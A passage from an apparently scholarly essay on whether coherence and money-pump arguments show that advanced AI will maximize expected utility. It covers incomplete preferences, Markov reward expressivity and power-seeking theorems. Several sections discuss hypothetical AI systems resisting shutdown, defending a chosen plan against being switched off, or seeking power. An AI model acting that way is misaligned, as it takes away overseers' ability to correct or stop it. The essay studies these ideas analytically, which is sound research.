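Now suppose she holds an offer of A. A recruiter proposes exchanging it for B and, if she agrees, exchanging B for A−. Neither exchange goes against her preferences, but if she accepts both, she has lost the raise for nothing. Philosophers call this a single-souring money pump, because it uses one option and a slightly worse, or "soured", version of it. Unlike the robot with circular preferences, she can avoid the loss without acting against her preferences.

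Thornley proposes a rule that she never choose an option strictly worse than one she has already turned down. When the recruiter offers A−, she has already turned down A, which is better, so she refuses and stays with B. Refusing does not make her worse off by her own standards, because she doesn't prefer A− to B.

Thornley shows that the rule won't make her act against a preference in other situations either, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she turned down A and must now choose between X and Y. The rule excludes X because X is worse than A, but she prefers X to Y. By transitivity, Y is also worse than A. She would have foreseen that turning down A could lead only to something worse, so she would not have turned it down.

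### Should an option you refused still count?

Gustafsson defends completeness with a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, which says that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Once the woman has exchanged A for B, she can no longer get A, and refusing A− because she used to have A would be like finishing a bad meal because you have paid for it. So she may rationally take A−. If she made a mistake, it was the first exchange, which a careful agent would have refused because it could leave her with something worse than A and couldn't bring her anything she preferred to A.

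He then builds a pump that exploits this carefulness. It needs A−−, which is a slightly worse version of A−, and B−, which is a slightly worse version of B. The woman holds A. The recruiter offers her A−, then A−−, then B, then B−, and leaves as soon as she accepts one of them. If she refuses all four, she keeps A. Working backward, she reasons as follows:

- At the fourth offer she would be choosing between B− and A. She has no preference, so she might take either.
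- At the third offer she can take B. Refusing might leave her with B−, which is worse, and can't bring her anything she prefers to B. So she would take B.
- At the second offer she would in effect be choosing between A−− and B, and she might take either.
- At the first offer she can take A−. Refusing might leave her with A−−, which is worse, and can't bring her anything she prefers to A−. So she takes A−.

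She has given up the raise, though she could have kept it by saying no four times. But if she follows Thornley's rule, she can say no four times without acting against any of her preferences. She will not take A−− after refusing A−, or B− after refusing B. So the argument for completeness depends on whether options she has refused may affect her later choices.

Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, and he thinks sticking to plans has its own problems. His principle is harder to defend as a way to predict what a machine will do. A machine can keep a list of the options it has refused, and using the list never requires it to give up an option it prefers. This takes some memory and foresight, which advanced AI systems should have. So this money pump gives little reason to expect that such systems will have complete preferences.

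Much of the rest of the case depends on the argument for completeness, because Gustafsson uses completeness to argue for transitivity. For continuity, the axiom that excludes infinitely bad outcomes, he finds only something close to a money pump. An agent that violates it might pay a cent to avoid a 10% chance of some terrible outcome, and still pay a cent when the chance is one in a billion. That may be unwise, but the agent does avoid a risk in return for its money.

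### Replies from Yudkowsky and Shah

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Thornley's post that he could supply the missing assumptions himself. If an agent's preferences are circular, he would charge it a penny for each exchange around the circle. If it has no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helps him extract money, since the agent has no reason to object. He said that adding these two steps to the complete class theorem gives at least one coherence theorem.

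Thornley answered that the rule about refused options gives an agent with gaps a reason to object to some exchanges. He also pointed out that the theorem requires transitive preferences, but the money pump rules out only circular ones. If an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but has no preference between X and Z, its preferences are neither circular nor transitive.

Another commenter found a pump for some of these agents. Suppose the agent is indifferent between X and Z. It starts with Z, pays a dollar for Y, and pays another dollar for X. It will then accept a dollar to go back to Z, because an indifferent agent will switch for any payment, however small. It ends up with Z again and has lost a dollar. Thornley accepted this. But if the agent has a gap between X and Z, a dollar may not be enough to make it switch, in which case the pump fails.

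Yudkowsky complained that the complete class theorem doesn't apply to a rock either, since a rock has no preferences, and that nobody would take this as a refutation. He asked for an example of a powerful system that steers the future, can't be viewed as maximizing expected utility, and isn't dominated. Thornley said that a rock is a poor comparison because we can represent it as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. He offered instead an arbitrarily powerful agent with a gap in its preferences like the woman's. This example meets the logical challenge, but it doesn't show that anyone will build such an agent or that one would arise by itself.

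Shah thought the dispute was largely about words, because every theorem has assumptions and an English summary always leaves some out. He agreed that no theorem assumes only that an agent avoids dominated strategies and concludes that it maximizes expected utility, but he found it odd to define "coherence theorem" that way. He and Thornley agreed that the complete class theorem holds for agents with complete and transitive preferences. Shah saw Thornley's point as a version of his own earlier one, that no coherence argument can show that an agent must have preferences at all.

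He is right that little of the mathematics is in dispute, but it matters when a summary leaves out the assumption that the agent's preferences are complete. A reader told only that any agent that isn't an expected utility maximizer will waste resources can conclude that AI systems will be pushed to become expected utility maximizers. If the summary includes the assumption, the reader has to ask why an AI system's preferences would be complete.

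### Would an agent fill in its own gaps?

A different argument is that an agent with gaps in its preferences would do better without them, even if it can avoid being pumped. John Wentworth once wrote that incomplete preferences need not lead to dominated strategies. He later changed his mind, and *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) explains why with an example about pizza.

Suppose John and David share a pizza. They are sometimes offered a different one in exchange, and either of them can veto the trade. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. John vetoes any trade of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any trade of anchovy for pepperoni. So they never get from mushroom to pepperoni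 by way of anchovy, although both would rather have pepperoni than mushroom.

They can fix this with a contract. John agrees to allow some exchanges of mushroom for anchovy, and David agrees to allow some exchanges of anchovy for pepperoni. Suppose they would end up with mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 20% and pepperoni 25% without the contract. If the contract moves ten percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and another ten from anchovy to pepperoni, the figures become 20%, 20% and 35%, and both are better off. The probabilities with which John and David allow these exchanges have to balance, so that anchovy stays at 20%. Wentworth and Lorell show that suitable probabilities exist, because raising John's makes anchovy steadily more common and raising David's makes it steadily rarer. They conclude that an agent with gaps like these in its preferences has an incentive to commit itself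 to more complete preferences, and will keep doing so until it maximizes a utility function.

Thornley replied that the veto causes the loss, not the gaps in their preferences. John and David turn down every exchange that either of them dislikes, without considering what it might lead to. He suggested that they instead compare whole sequences of exchanges, rule out any sequence if another available one ends with something at least as good for both and better for one, and choose freely among the rest. If they know that they can exchange mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, they will not stay with mushroom. This rule gives them the benefit of the contract without removing the gaps.

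Wentworth objected that real agents rarely know which offers are coming. Thornley answered by treating an uncertain future as a gamble. Suppose the woman holds A−. If she exchanges it for B, she has a 10% chance of later ending up with A, and otherwise she keeps B. This gamble scores an average of 4.26 against 6 for A− on the weighting that favors pay, and 5.84 against 4 on the weighting that favors love. She has no preference between the gamble and A−, so she can keep A− without following a dominated strategy.

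A commenter disagreed. However things turn out, the gamble gives her either A, which is better than A−, or B, which she can't compare with it. Surely she should take it? But if that were enough to require a preference, her preferences would run in a circle. Write A+ and B+ for slightly improved versions of A and B. The same reasoning would require all of the following:

- She prefers B to a coin toss between B− and A+.
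- She prefers that coin toss to A.
- She prefers A to a coin toss between A− and B+.
- She prefers that coin toss to B.

In each line, the option she is supposed to prefer is better than the alternative if the coin lands one way, and the two are not comparable if it lands the other way. A careful agent should not accept a requirement that leads back to circular preferences.

That doesn't leave her free to choose between gambles however she likes. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) discuss a case in which two plausible principles conflict. Suppose a coin toss has put A in one of two closed boxes and B in the other, and someone then adds a dollar to the right-hand box. The left-hand box offers an even chance of A or B, and the right-hand box offers an even chance of A plus a dollar or B plus a dollar, which seems a good reason to prefer the right-hand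 box. Yet whichever way the coin fell, she doesn't prefer what is in the right-hand box to what is in the left-hand one. Francis and Gustafsson argue that she must prefer the right-hand box. She can do so without filling any gaps in her preferences, because the extra dollar raises the average score on both of her weightings.

Wentworth and Lorell's argument still holds in a narrower form. They acknowledge that their traders are short-sighted while trading but far-sighted when signing the contract, and suggest that this might describe a system whose preferences a designer, evolution or training has shaped in advance. Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer could have reason to fill in the gaps in a short-sighted agent's preferences. The agent itself has no such reason, because it never notices the better offers it missed.

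Even the designer gains only if some kinds of offer are more likely than others. Suppose there is a 50% chance that later offers will cause an agent a loss if it picks A over B, and a 50% chance that they will cause it a loss if it picks B over A. If the agent picks A with probability p, its chance of a loss is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so giving it a firm preference would make no difference.

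### Petersen's theorems

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a formal basis for Thornley's position. At each choice, Petersen's agent considers the plans that are still open and acceptable to it, rules out any that was strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point, and follows any of the rest. The rule only breaks ties, so the agent never has to act against a preference. Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain in any finite series of choices. The proof covers uncertain outcomes and doesn't require transitive preferences, as long as no cycle of preferences contains a strict one. An agent that follows the rule without looking ahead at all might still end up with a loss, but nobody can force it into one.

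This answers the claim that incomplete preferences must lead to dominated strategies. Another worry is that the rule gradually removes the gaps in the agent's preferences. Each time the agent refuses an option, it rules out some later choices, so after enough choices it might behave exactly like an expected utility maximizer. Petersen calls this trammelling.

Petersen argues that trammelling doesn't happen when the agent can foresee its options. For example, a mule that can't compare hay with water picks one and walks toward it. From then on we can predict where it will go, but it could equally well have picked the other. When unexpected options turn up, some trammelling can occur, but Petersen proves a limit on it. If the options fall into classes such that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes, then the agent's choice always remains arbitrary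 among at least as many options as there are classes.

The limit is only partly reassuring, because many agents with gaps in their preferences don't have such classes. The theorem covers gaps that no improvement can close. The woman can't currently compare the musician's job with the accountant's, but she would prefer a version of the musician's job with high enough pay to both. That better-paid job is comparable with everything, so her options can't be divided into separate classes.

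Wentworth raised a more basic objection. Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down, and for that purpose the system's behavior is what matters. If the system picks a plan at the start and then acts as though it had complete preferences, it may defend that plan against anyone who tries to switch it off, even though it could have picked a different one. Petersen replied that one course of action is very little evidence of an agent's preferences. If the agent were offered the same options again, it might choose differently, and it would still see no reason to give anything up to switch from one acceptable option to another. Petersen seems right about preferences, but whether incomplete preferences make a system safe to switch off depends on further features of Thornley's proposal, which Petersen's theorems don't cover.

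A related objection is that always keeping B when A− is on offer is the same as preferring B to A−. Thornley agrees that the agent has acquired a preference if the word means only reliable choice in that situation. But he argues that an agent with a full preference for B over A− would also take every gamble that made B more likely and A− less likely. The woman has no interest in doing that. She keeps B only because she has turned down A, and if she had never held A, she might well take A−.

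### Would an advanced AI remove every weakness?

Even if money pumps established all the axioms, it would not follow that advanced AI systems satisfy them, because a system might be exploitable and still function perfectly well. The philosopher Adam Bales accepts that there will be strong pressure from people, competition and AI systems themselves to make AI more capable, and that this will probably make it less exploitable, but he doubts that it will remove every way of exploiting it.

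Company boards are one of his examples. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each can have consistent preferences, but if they decide by majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. A trader could in principle exploit this cycle to take money from the company. Many boards decide by majority vote despite fierce competition between companies, presumably because no trader exploits them or because voting has advantages that outweigh the risk.

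The same may be true of an AI system. To exploit its preferences, someone has to know what they are and control the goods in question. A person in that position usually has easier methods, such as lying to the system or knowing more than it does about the stock market. Removing the last inconsistencies also takes effort that developers could use to make the system better at finance, and calculating expected utility exactly becomes impossibly slow when the descriptions of the world are detailed enough.

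A system with circular preferences might even have reason not to correct them in its successor. Suppose it prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, and builds a successor that prefers X to Z. The successor will spend resources to get X when it could have had Z, which the first system prefers.

Bales concludes that the pressure against exploitable preferences will bring AI systems closer to expected utility maximization than they would otherwise be, especially in situations they meet often. He doesn't expect them to match it exactly. He is less sceptical than Thornley about completeness, and suspects that a money pump for it works if we only want to model a system's behavior. But he agrees that we would learn little from knowing that a system acts as if it maximized expected utility, unless we also knew something about its utility function.

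This is partly because every loss in these arguments is relative to some list of outcomes. The robot that paid three cents wasted its money only if it did not value the exchanges themselves. Gustafsson, much like Broome, treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them, but a machine's preferences may depend on differences that a rational person would ignore.

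## Does it matter whether utility is assigned to states or to whole histories?

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo uses the example of a traveler who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, another $50 to go on to Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveler has wasted $150 if they care only about money and which city they are in, but perhaps not if they like round trips. The trip is incoherent if utility depends on states. If utility depends on whole histories, the trip can be coherent, but so can anything else the traveler might do.

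### Ngo's two definitions

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern an agent's preferences among mutually exclusive outcomes at a single moment, but claims about advanced AI concern a machine's observed behavior over months or years. Ngo therefore looked for a definition of coherence that would fit a series of observed choices, and he considered two.

In his state definition, an outcome is a snapshot of the universe at one instant. Behavior is coherent if some utility function gives each state a fixed value and the agent always chooses the action with the highest expected total, counting the state it leads to and the best that could follow. Write V(city, money) for that total, and suppose the traveler starts with $500 and could have stayed put each time. The three trips imply that

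- V(San Jose, $450) is at least V(San Francisco, $500),
- V(Berkeley, $400) is at least V(San Jose, $450), and
- V(San Francisco, $350) is at least V(Berkeley, $400).

So being in San Francisco with $350 is at least as good as being there with $500, which is false for anyone who wants money.

In Ngo's history definition, an outcome is the entire course of the universe. The traveler's utility function can then rank histories with the round trip above all others, and a trivial utility function of this kind fits any series of choices. Yudkowsky treats circular trips as incoherent, so he must be assigning utility to states. But no coherence theorem requires this, so it needs a separate argument, and Ngo knew of no compelling one.

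Ngo also has three objections to the state definition. One is that no theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time, so the traveler's preferences may have changed in Berkeley. He doesn't think this matters much for advanced AI, because the better a machine is at achieving its goals, the more it loses if they change.

A more serious objection is that the definition excludes some reasonable goals. Suppose an author wants to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. It may be that no snapshot shows whether the author has succeeded, since records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Shah gave the similar example of a musician who wants to play a whole song, and who wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that they had played the rest. Many people also want to keep their promises or avoid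 lying, which are concerns about what they do along the way.

Ngo's last objection resembles Dreier's point about dates. Nobody returns to exactly the same state. The traveler, for instance, comes back to San Francisco older and with memories of Berkeley. We usually ignore such details. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call them inconsistent, even though only accepting the second offer leaves them with both an ice cream and a memory of refusing one. But no theorem prevents an agent from caring a great deal about that memory. Sometimes it would be right to care, as when a robot checks a side street and comes back having learned something.

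Ngo concluded that the state definition rules out any behavior only if we sort states by the features that people consider important. The theorems don't mention those features, so he preferred to talk about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgment. He later added a note saying he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the general argument. While revising the essay, he found further problems with the state definition. An agent that is indifferent between all states may do anything, and strange enough beliefs can give an agent good reason for any behavior.

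His doubt seems justified, because the two definitions are extremes. Utility might also depend on the state at one particular time, or on a sum of separate rewards for each step, and one can prove more in those cases.

### A theorem about final states

In 2024, Wentworth and Lorell proved that some policies aren't optimal for any utility function that depends only on the state at some final time, unless the function gives every final state the same value. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state at every step and that each action has one certain result.

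Take a robot in a building with three rooms, A, B and C. At each step it can move to any room or stay where it is, and its policy is always to stay. If it starts in A it ends in A, although it could have ended in B or C, so for the policy to be optimal A must be at least as good as both. The same reasoning applies to B and C, so all three must be equally good, which means the robot isn't trying to reach any particular room. This conclusion depends on the robot being able to move. If it couldn't, its behavior would fit every utility function over rooms.

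The general proof uses dynamic programming, which means working backward from the end. Write u(S) for the utility of final state S, and V(S, t) for the best final utility that the agent can still reach from S at time t. Then V(S, T) = u(S), and at earlier times

V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1),

where the maximum is over the states S′ that the agent can reach from S in one step. A policy is optimal if it always moves to a state with the highest V.

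Suppose that at some time step the policy moves from one state to A when it could have moved to B, and from another state to B when it could have moved to A. If the policy is optimal, V(A, t) must equal V(B, t). So if the policy leads from A to final state X and from B to final state Y, X and Y must have the same utility. Cycles of choices force final states to have equal utility in the same way. If these equalities link all the final states, the utility function must be constant. Otherwise, one can group the final states that must have equal utility, rank each group above those the policy passes up for it, and use a group's rank as its utility.

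The proof doesn't involve a trader or a money pump, so it avoids one of Bales's doubts, that a real AI system may never meet anyone able to exploit it. Wentworth and Lorell expect the result to hold approximately for agents that are only nearly optimal, with nearly equal utilities in place of equal ones. But the proof fails when the agent is uncertain about the current state, partly because such an agent may have reason to leave itself reminders.

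How much the theorem excludes depends on how one treats ties. With three rooms and one move left, there are 27 policies, since the robot can choose any of three rooms from each of three starting points. Only the six that send the robot to a different room from each starting point require all three rooms to have equal utility. Under any other policy, there is a room the robot never chooses, and a utility function that gives that room 0 and the others 1 fits the policy.

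In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, also from 2024, Wentworth considers a stricter rule that requires an agent to choose at random when its best options tie, so that a fixed choice reveals a definite preference. Suppose an agent always swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie. If it may break ties however it likes, its choices imply only that the three foods are equally good, and it may still care about other things. Under the stricter rule, its choices contradict each other. Of the 27 policies for the three rooms, only the three that head for the same room from everywhere satisfy the stricter rule.

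Wentworth also shows how to check a system's planning without knowing its goal, if the system stores an estimate of each state's value at each time. In his example, a player starts with a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it, and only the final number earns points. From 23, the player can keep 23 or move to 25, 22 or 70. So the stored value of 23 at turn 5 should equal the highest value stored for those four numbers at turn 6. If the turn 6 values are 30, 35, 20 and 38, the value of 23 at turn 5 should be 38. A value of 50 would be inconsistent with them, however many points each final number earns.

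### Rewards along the way

All of this breaks down if earlier steps can earn rewards of their own. A comment by Wentworth gives the reason in terms of stored values. Take any table of values V, however inconsistent, and set the final utilities equal to its last entries. Then give each step from state x at time t to state x′ the reward

V(x, t) − V(x′, t + 1).

Along any path these rewards cancel, so the total the agent can still earn from any state equals that state's value in the table, and all actions tie. Subtracting a point for every action that departs from a particular policy makes that policy the only optimal one. With rewards chosen this way, the robot that always stays in its room is also a maximizer.

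Wentworth and Lorell think this is why people wrongly conclude that coherence has no content. They say it is more useful to claim that a system maximizes utility over some specific things, and that the theorem is informative when those things are far from the present decision. They compare this to an electric field, where charges in the right places can produce any field, but only some fields are possible in empty space. Similarly, a few rewards along the way make the theorem only a little less informative, as long as there are long stretches without any.

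The theorem also no longer constrains behavior if each state includes a record of the path to it. A commenter gave the example of a building with a front door and a side door, each of which leads to both Prize Room A and Prize Room B. An agent that goes to A from the front door and to B from the side door can't prefer one room to the other. But if the agent gets three points for going straight ahead, and each state records how the agent got there, then "Room A by the front door" and "Room A by the side door" are different states, and the agent's choices are optimal. Contradictions can arise only where paths merge, and paths never merge if every state contains its history.

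One might reply that real states contain their histories. The laws of physics are in principle reversible, so the position and speed of every molecule in 2050 would reveal whether someone told a lie in 2026. A preference for never lying is then equivalent to an extremely complicated preference about molecules. Another commenter on the theorem called this an irrelevant technicality, because different paths lead to the same result as far as anyone can measure. An agent that cares only about what a ledger will show in 2050 can do whatever it likes before then, as long as it alters the ledger in time. If nobody could alter the ledger, the agent would in effect care about the history itself.

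That reply works, but it relies on what people can measure. Someone has to decide which differences between states to ignore, much as Ngo said.

### Using resources to measure preferences

Wentworth has suggested using resources such as money or energy to make this decision. In his proposal, an agent prefers X to Y if it spends resources to get from Y to X. Money works as a measure because more of it is better, other things being equal, and because amounts of it add up.

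If someone spends $3 trading pizza toppings and ends up with the one they started with, either they have no utility function over toppings, or they don't prefer more money when the topping is the same. They may still have a utility function over the order in which they held the pizzas, but Wentworth doesn't find that interesting. He cares about systems that can steer part of the world toward a narrow range of results, and a system that throws away resources will probably be bad at this.

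This proposal gives a reason for choosing one description of outcomes over another, which the theorems alone don't. But it assumes that the agent wants the resource. That assumption usually rests on instrumental convergence, so using the proposal to argue that AI systems will want resources is circular. The proposal is more useful for finding an agent's other goals when we already know it wants the resource. For example, if we know that a company's purchasing software tries to save money, we can use its spending to find out its other goals.

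Wentworth also points out that nobody knows how to recognize a resource in an unfamiliar setting. For example, we would have no general method for working out what serves as money in a simulated world with strange physics.

### Caring about the result and caring about the way there

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks an agent can plan for the distant future and care about other things too. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), he distinguishes preferences about the state of the world after a course of action, usually long after, from all other preferences. A restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to exchange one pizza for another may enjoy making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen, which is a preference of the second kind.

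Byrnes is interested in corrigible AI, which lets people switch it off or change its goals. Such a system doesn't disable its off switch or try to get anyone to press it, and it repairs the switch if it breaks. Byrnes suspects that no system with preferences only about future states can behave like this. He proposes instead a system that scores each possible plan on whether there will eventually be many paperclips and on whether people will remain in control throughout, and then combines the scores. The second score has to cover the whole period, because a system that considered only whether people end up in control could take power from them and give it back later.

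He discusses several objections himself:

- The system might misunderstand "people remain in control" in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes regards this as an open problem.
- It might rewrite itself to drop the concern for human control. He replies that a plan to do so would itself score badly on human control, though the system might still do it by accident.
- It would produce fewer paperclips than a system that cared about nothing else. He accepts this as unavoidable, and points out that people have invented rocket engines while caring about more than results.

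Commenters raised other problems. One asked how the system would combine the scores. Suppose a plan gets one point per paperclip, plus 1,000 points if people stay in control. The system will give up 500 extra paperclips to keep people in control, but not a million, so the safeguard may fail as the system becomes more capable. Multiplying the scores avoids that failure, but the commenter expected it to have other bad solutions. Byrnes replied that he was arguing against the view that this approach can't work, and that he had no finished design.

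Another objection is that "people remain in control" is about future states, since it only requires people to be in control at every future moment. Byrnes answered that an agent that cares about both the year 3000 and the year 4000 still has preferences about future states in his sense. His distinction depends on how much weight the agent gives to moments while the plan is under way, so it is about timing and comes in degrees. This fits the theorem about final states, which is informative when rewards come late but not when they come at every step.

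A deeper problem is that a history contains only what actually happens, while people who want an off switch want the system to turn off if they press it, whether or not they ever do. A system that prefers histories in which someone presses the switch has reason to get someone to press it, and one that prefers histories in which nobody does has reason to prevent anyone from pressing it. Byrnes thought a sufficiently broad view of each history, including what the system is trying to do, could take account of this. The commenter doubted that a system could optimize over histories that include its own reasoning.

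Byrnes also commented that Wentworth's essay about stored values seemed to allow only for systems that coherently pursue a distant goal and uninteresting objects like rocks. A third possibility is a person who wants to get out of debt eventually and also to act with honor at all times. Their choices might fit no utility function over their final bank balance, but they could still plan very well.

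### What rewards for each step can't express

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Most researchers who use it add up discounted Markov rewards, each of which depends only on the latest state, action and next state, rather than assigning utility to final states or whole histories. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some goals can't be expressed this way.

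"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" describes a designer, Alice, who chooses rewards to make a learner, Bob, carry out a task. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. The paper gives examples of each kind that no Markov reward can express. One is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, with any of the four directions acceptable. If the state records only Bob's position, no Markov reward makes those four policies better than all the rest.

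The delivery robot can illustrate their simplest proof. Suppose it goes back and forth between the depot and one customer, and its owner wants it to use the canal path in one direction and the road in the other, in either order. The state records only which end the robot is at. Let c₁ and d₁ be the rewards for going out by canal and by road, and c₂ and d₂ the rewards for coming back by canal and by road. Leaving out discounting, which doesn't affect the argument, each round trip earns the following:

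| Out | Back | Acceptable? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canal | Road | Yes | c₁ + d₂ |
| Road | Canal | Yes | d₁ + c₂ |
| Canal | Canal | No | c₁ + c₂ |
| Road | Road | No | d₁ + d₂ |

The two acceptable policies together earn c₁ + c₂ + d₁ + d₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Therefore, no choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones.

If the state also recorded the robot's route out, the owner could reward it for coming back the other way. Abel and colleagues recognize that rewards based on history would help, but they study the case where the states are already fixed. They also developed a fast algorithm that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable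 reward. The share of sets that had one fell as the policies within a set became less alike.

These limits are not the same as limits on what a reward maximizer can do. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) that, like the trivial utility function, a Markov reward can make any single deterministic policy optimal if the policy depends only on the present state. So if we watch one robot always go out by canal and come back by road, we can't conclude that it isn't maximizing such a reward. If it took different routes from the same state depending on what had happened before, we could conclude that either it wasn't maximizing a Markov reward or the routes were equally good under that reward.

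Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what preferences among histories must be like for a Markov reward to represent them. If the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, there is always a reward that depends on the whole history, namely the change in utility that each new step brings. For a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, they need a fifth axiom. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same step t before each of them. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires that

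u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may differ from step to step. The step may make the difference between the futures matter less, but it can't reverse the agent's preference between them. The robot's owner violates the axiom. After a trip out by canal, the owner prefers a return by road, and after a trip out by road, the owner prefers a return by canal.

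The author who wants a reader every year doesn't violate it. Suppose each year's observation includes whether anyone read the book. A year with a reader gets a reward of 0 and a discount of 1, and a year without one gets a reward of −1 and a discount of 0. The total is 0 if the book has a reader every year. Otherwise it is −1, because nothing after the first failure counts. A constant discount above 0 couldn't do this, since further failures would keep lowering the total. So a goal can still be a sum of rewards for separate steps even if no single state could show whether it was met.

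Abel and Mark Ho return to both results in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026). They point out that a reward of 7 means nothing until we say which preferences it represents, and that different assumptions about how rewards correspond to preferences could lead to different theorems. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions for three more kinds of task, including "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. People's ability to switch off an AI system is one such concern.

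### Which differences should count?

Coherence rules out some behavior only if different paths can lead to the same outcome, the agent cares about some differences between outcomes, and we know something about its options. Someone must also choose what counts as an outcome. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes that choice explicit by defining preferences relative to a chosen "state system", which may be the full history. An agent can then rank the same plan differently after a traumatic past than after a happy one without being inconsistent.

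A reader of Ngo's essay proposed a way to draw up the list. Two histories count as the same outcome if no person, company, training process or anything else in our world that selects for results is likely to select one over the other. Under this rule, a robot's random sequence of twitches belongs to the same outcome as many other sequences, because nobody cares exactly how it twitches, so no utility function can single that sequence out. Ngo replied that this argument depends on facts about which goals we expect to find, and that coherence then adds little.

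He is right about where the list comes from, but coherence may still let us predict things that we couldn't predict from the list alone. For example, if we have good evidence that a delivery robot cares about arrival times and battery charge, coherence implies that it won't use two units of charge to save a minute on one street while refusing to use one unit to save a minute on the next, provided that its circumstances are otherwise the same.

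Researchers disagree about how far into the future an advanced AI system's concerns would extend. Some argue that people build capable agents because they know what result they want but not how to get it, so such an agent must choose most of its steps for their results. Others reply that people often refuse to lie even when lying would help them and nobody would find out, and that AI systems that have to cooperate with others may do better if they visibly have similar scruples. These views are compatible if the scruples leave enough options open. A robot that refuses to cross private land can still always take the fastest remaining route. But if it pays for a shortcut across a public park, then turns down a free and equally fast one across a private field, an observer who doesn't know about the refusal may wrongly conclude that it has no consistent preference for arriving early.

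## Which utility functions give an agent reason to seek power?

Omohundro expected his chess robot to resist shutdown, but a robot that valued being off would shut itself down at once and would still be a utility maximizer. So anyone who thinks that maximizers in general are dangerous has to show that most utility functions give an agent reason to stay on. Whether they do depends on what the functions assign utility to.

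### Counting end states and counting histories

Suppose an agent first chooses "on" or "off" and then presses one of three buttons. If it chose "on", the buttons lead to three different end states. If it chose "off", the buttons do nothing, and it reaches a fourth end state. If each end state's utility is a random number between 0 and 1, each is equally likely to have the highest utility. The agent can reach three of the four only by choosing "on", so "on" is best with probability 3/4.

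A utility function can instead assign utilities to whole sequences of actions and observations. The six sequences are "on" followed by each of the three buttons and "off" followed by each of the three. Pressing the first dead button now counts as a different outcome from pressing the second. Half the sequences begin with "on", so "on" is best with probability 1/2.

The gap widens if the agent acts for longer. Suppose it presses a button ten times. While the agent is on, each press takes it to one of three rooms, which it can see. While it is off, it sees only darkness. If it stays on, ten presses allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of rooms.

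| What utility depends on | Possibilities after "on" | Possibilities after "off" | Chance that "on" is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final state | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| The sequence of observations | 59,049 | 1 | 99.998% |
| The sequence of actions and observations | 59,049 | 59,049 | 50% |

The 50% doesn't depend on the numbers being uniformly random. Each sequence that begins with "on" can be paired with one that begins with "off". If a utility function makes "on" best, swapping the two utilities within each pair gives a function that makes "off" best, and swapping again restores the original. So the functions that favor "on" and those that favor "off" match one to one. The same argument works for any first choice, as long as the result of every action is certain and the agent always has the same number of actions to choose from.

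The trivial utility functions that fit twitching robots belong in the last row of the table, where maximization gives no reason to expect an agent to stay on. If all we know about an agent is that it has coherent preferences about final states, we have some reason to expect it to stay on. The difference between rows can also depend on what the agent observes. If its screen displayed the last button it pressed, even when off, there would be 59,049 sequences of observations after "off" as well, and the second row would become the same as the third.

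Chess programs show a similar tendency. In 1994 the computer scientists Don Beal and Martin Smith studied programs that scored positions with random numbers. These programs played better when they looked further ahead, apparently because a move that keeps more options open leads to more positions, and so to more chances of a high score. Having many legal moves is also useful in real chess.

### The power-seeking theorems

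Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that this tendency exists in many Markov decision processes where rewards depend only on states. Shah is one of the authors. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a range of possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V*(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from s, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the factor in front converts the remaining total into an average per step.

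Suppose the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent in the button example stays forever in whichever end state it reaches. After "off" it can expect 1/2 per step, the average of one random number. After "on" it can expect 3/4, the average of the highest of three. An action seeks power, in this sense, if it leads to states with more power than the alternatives do, whether or not the agent wants power or has any idea of it.

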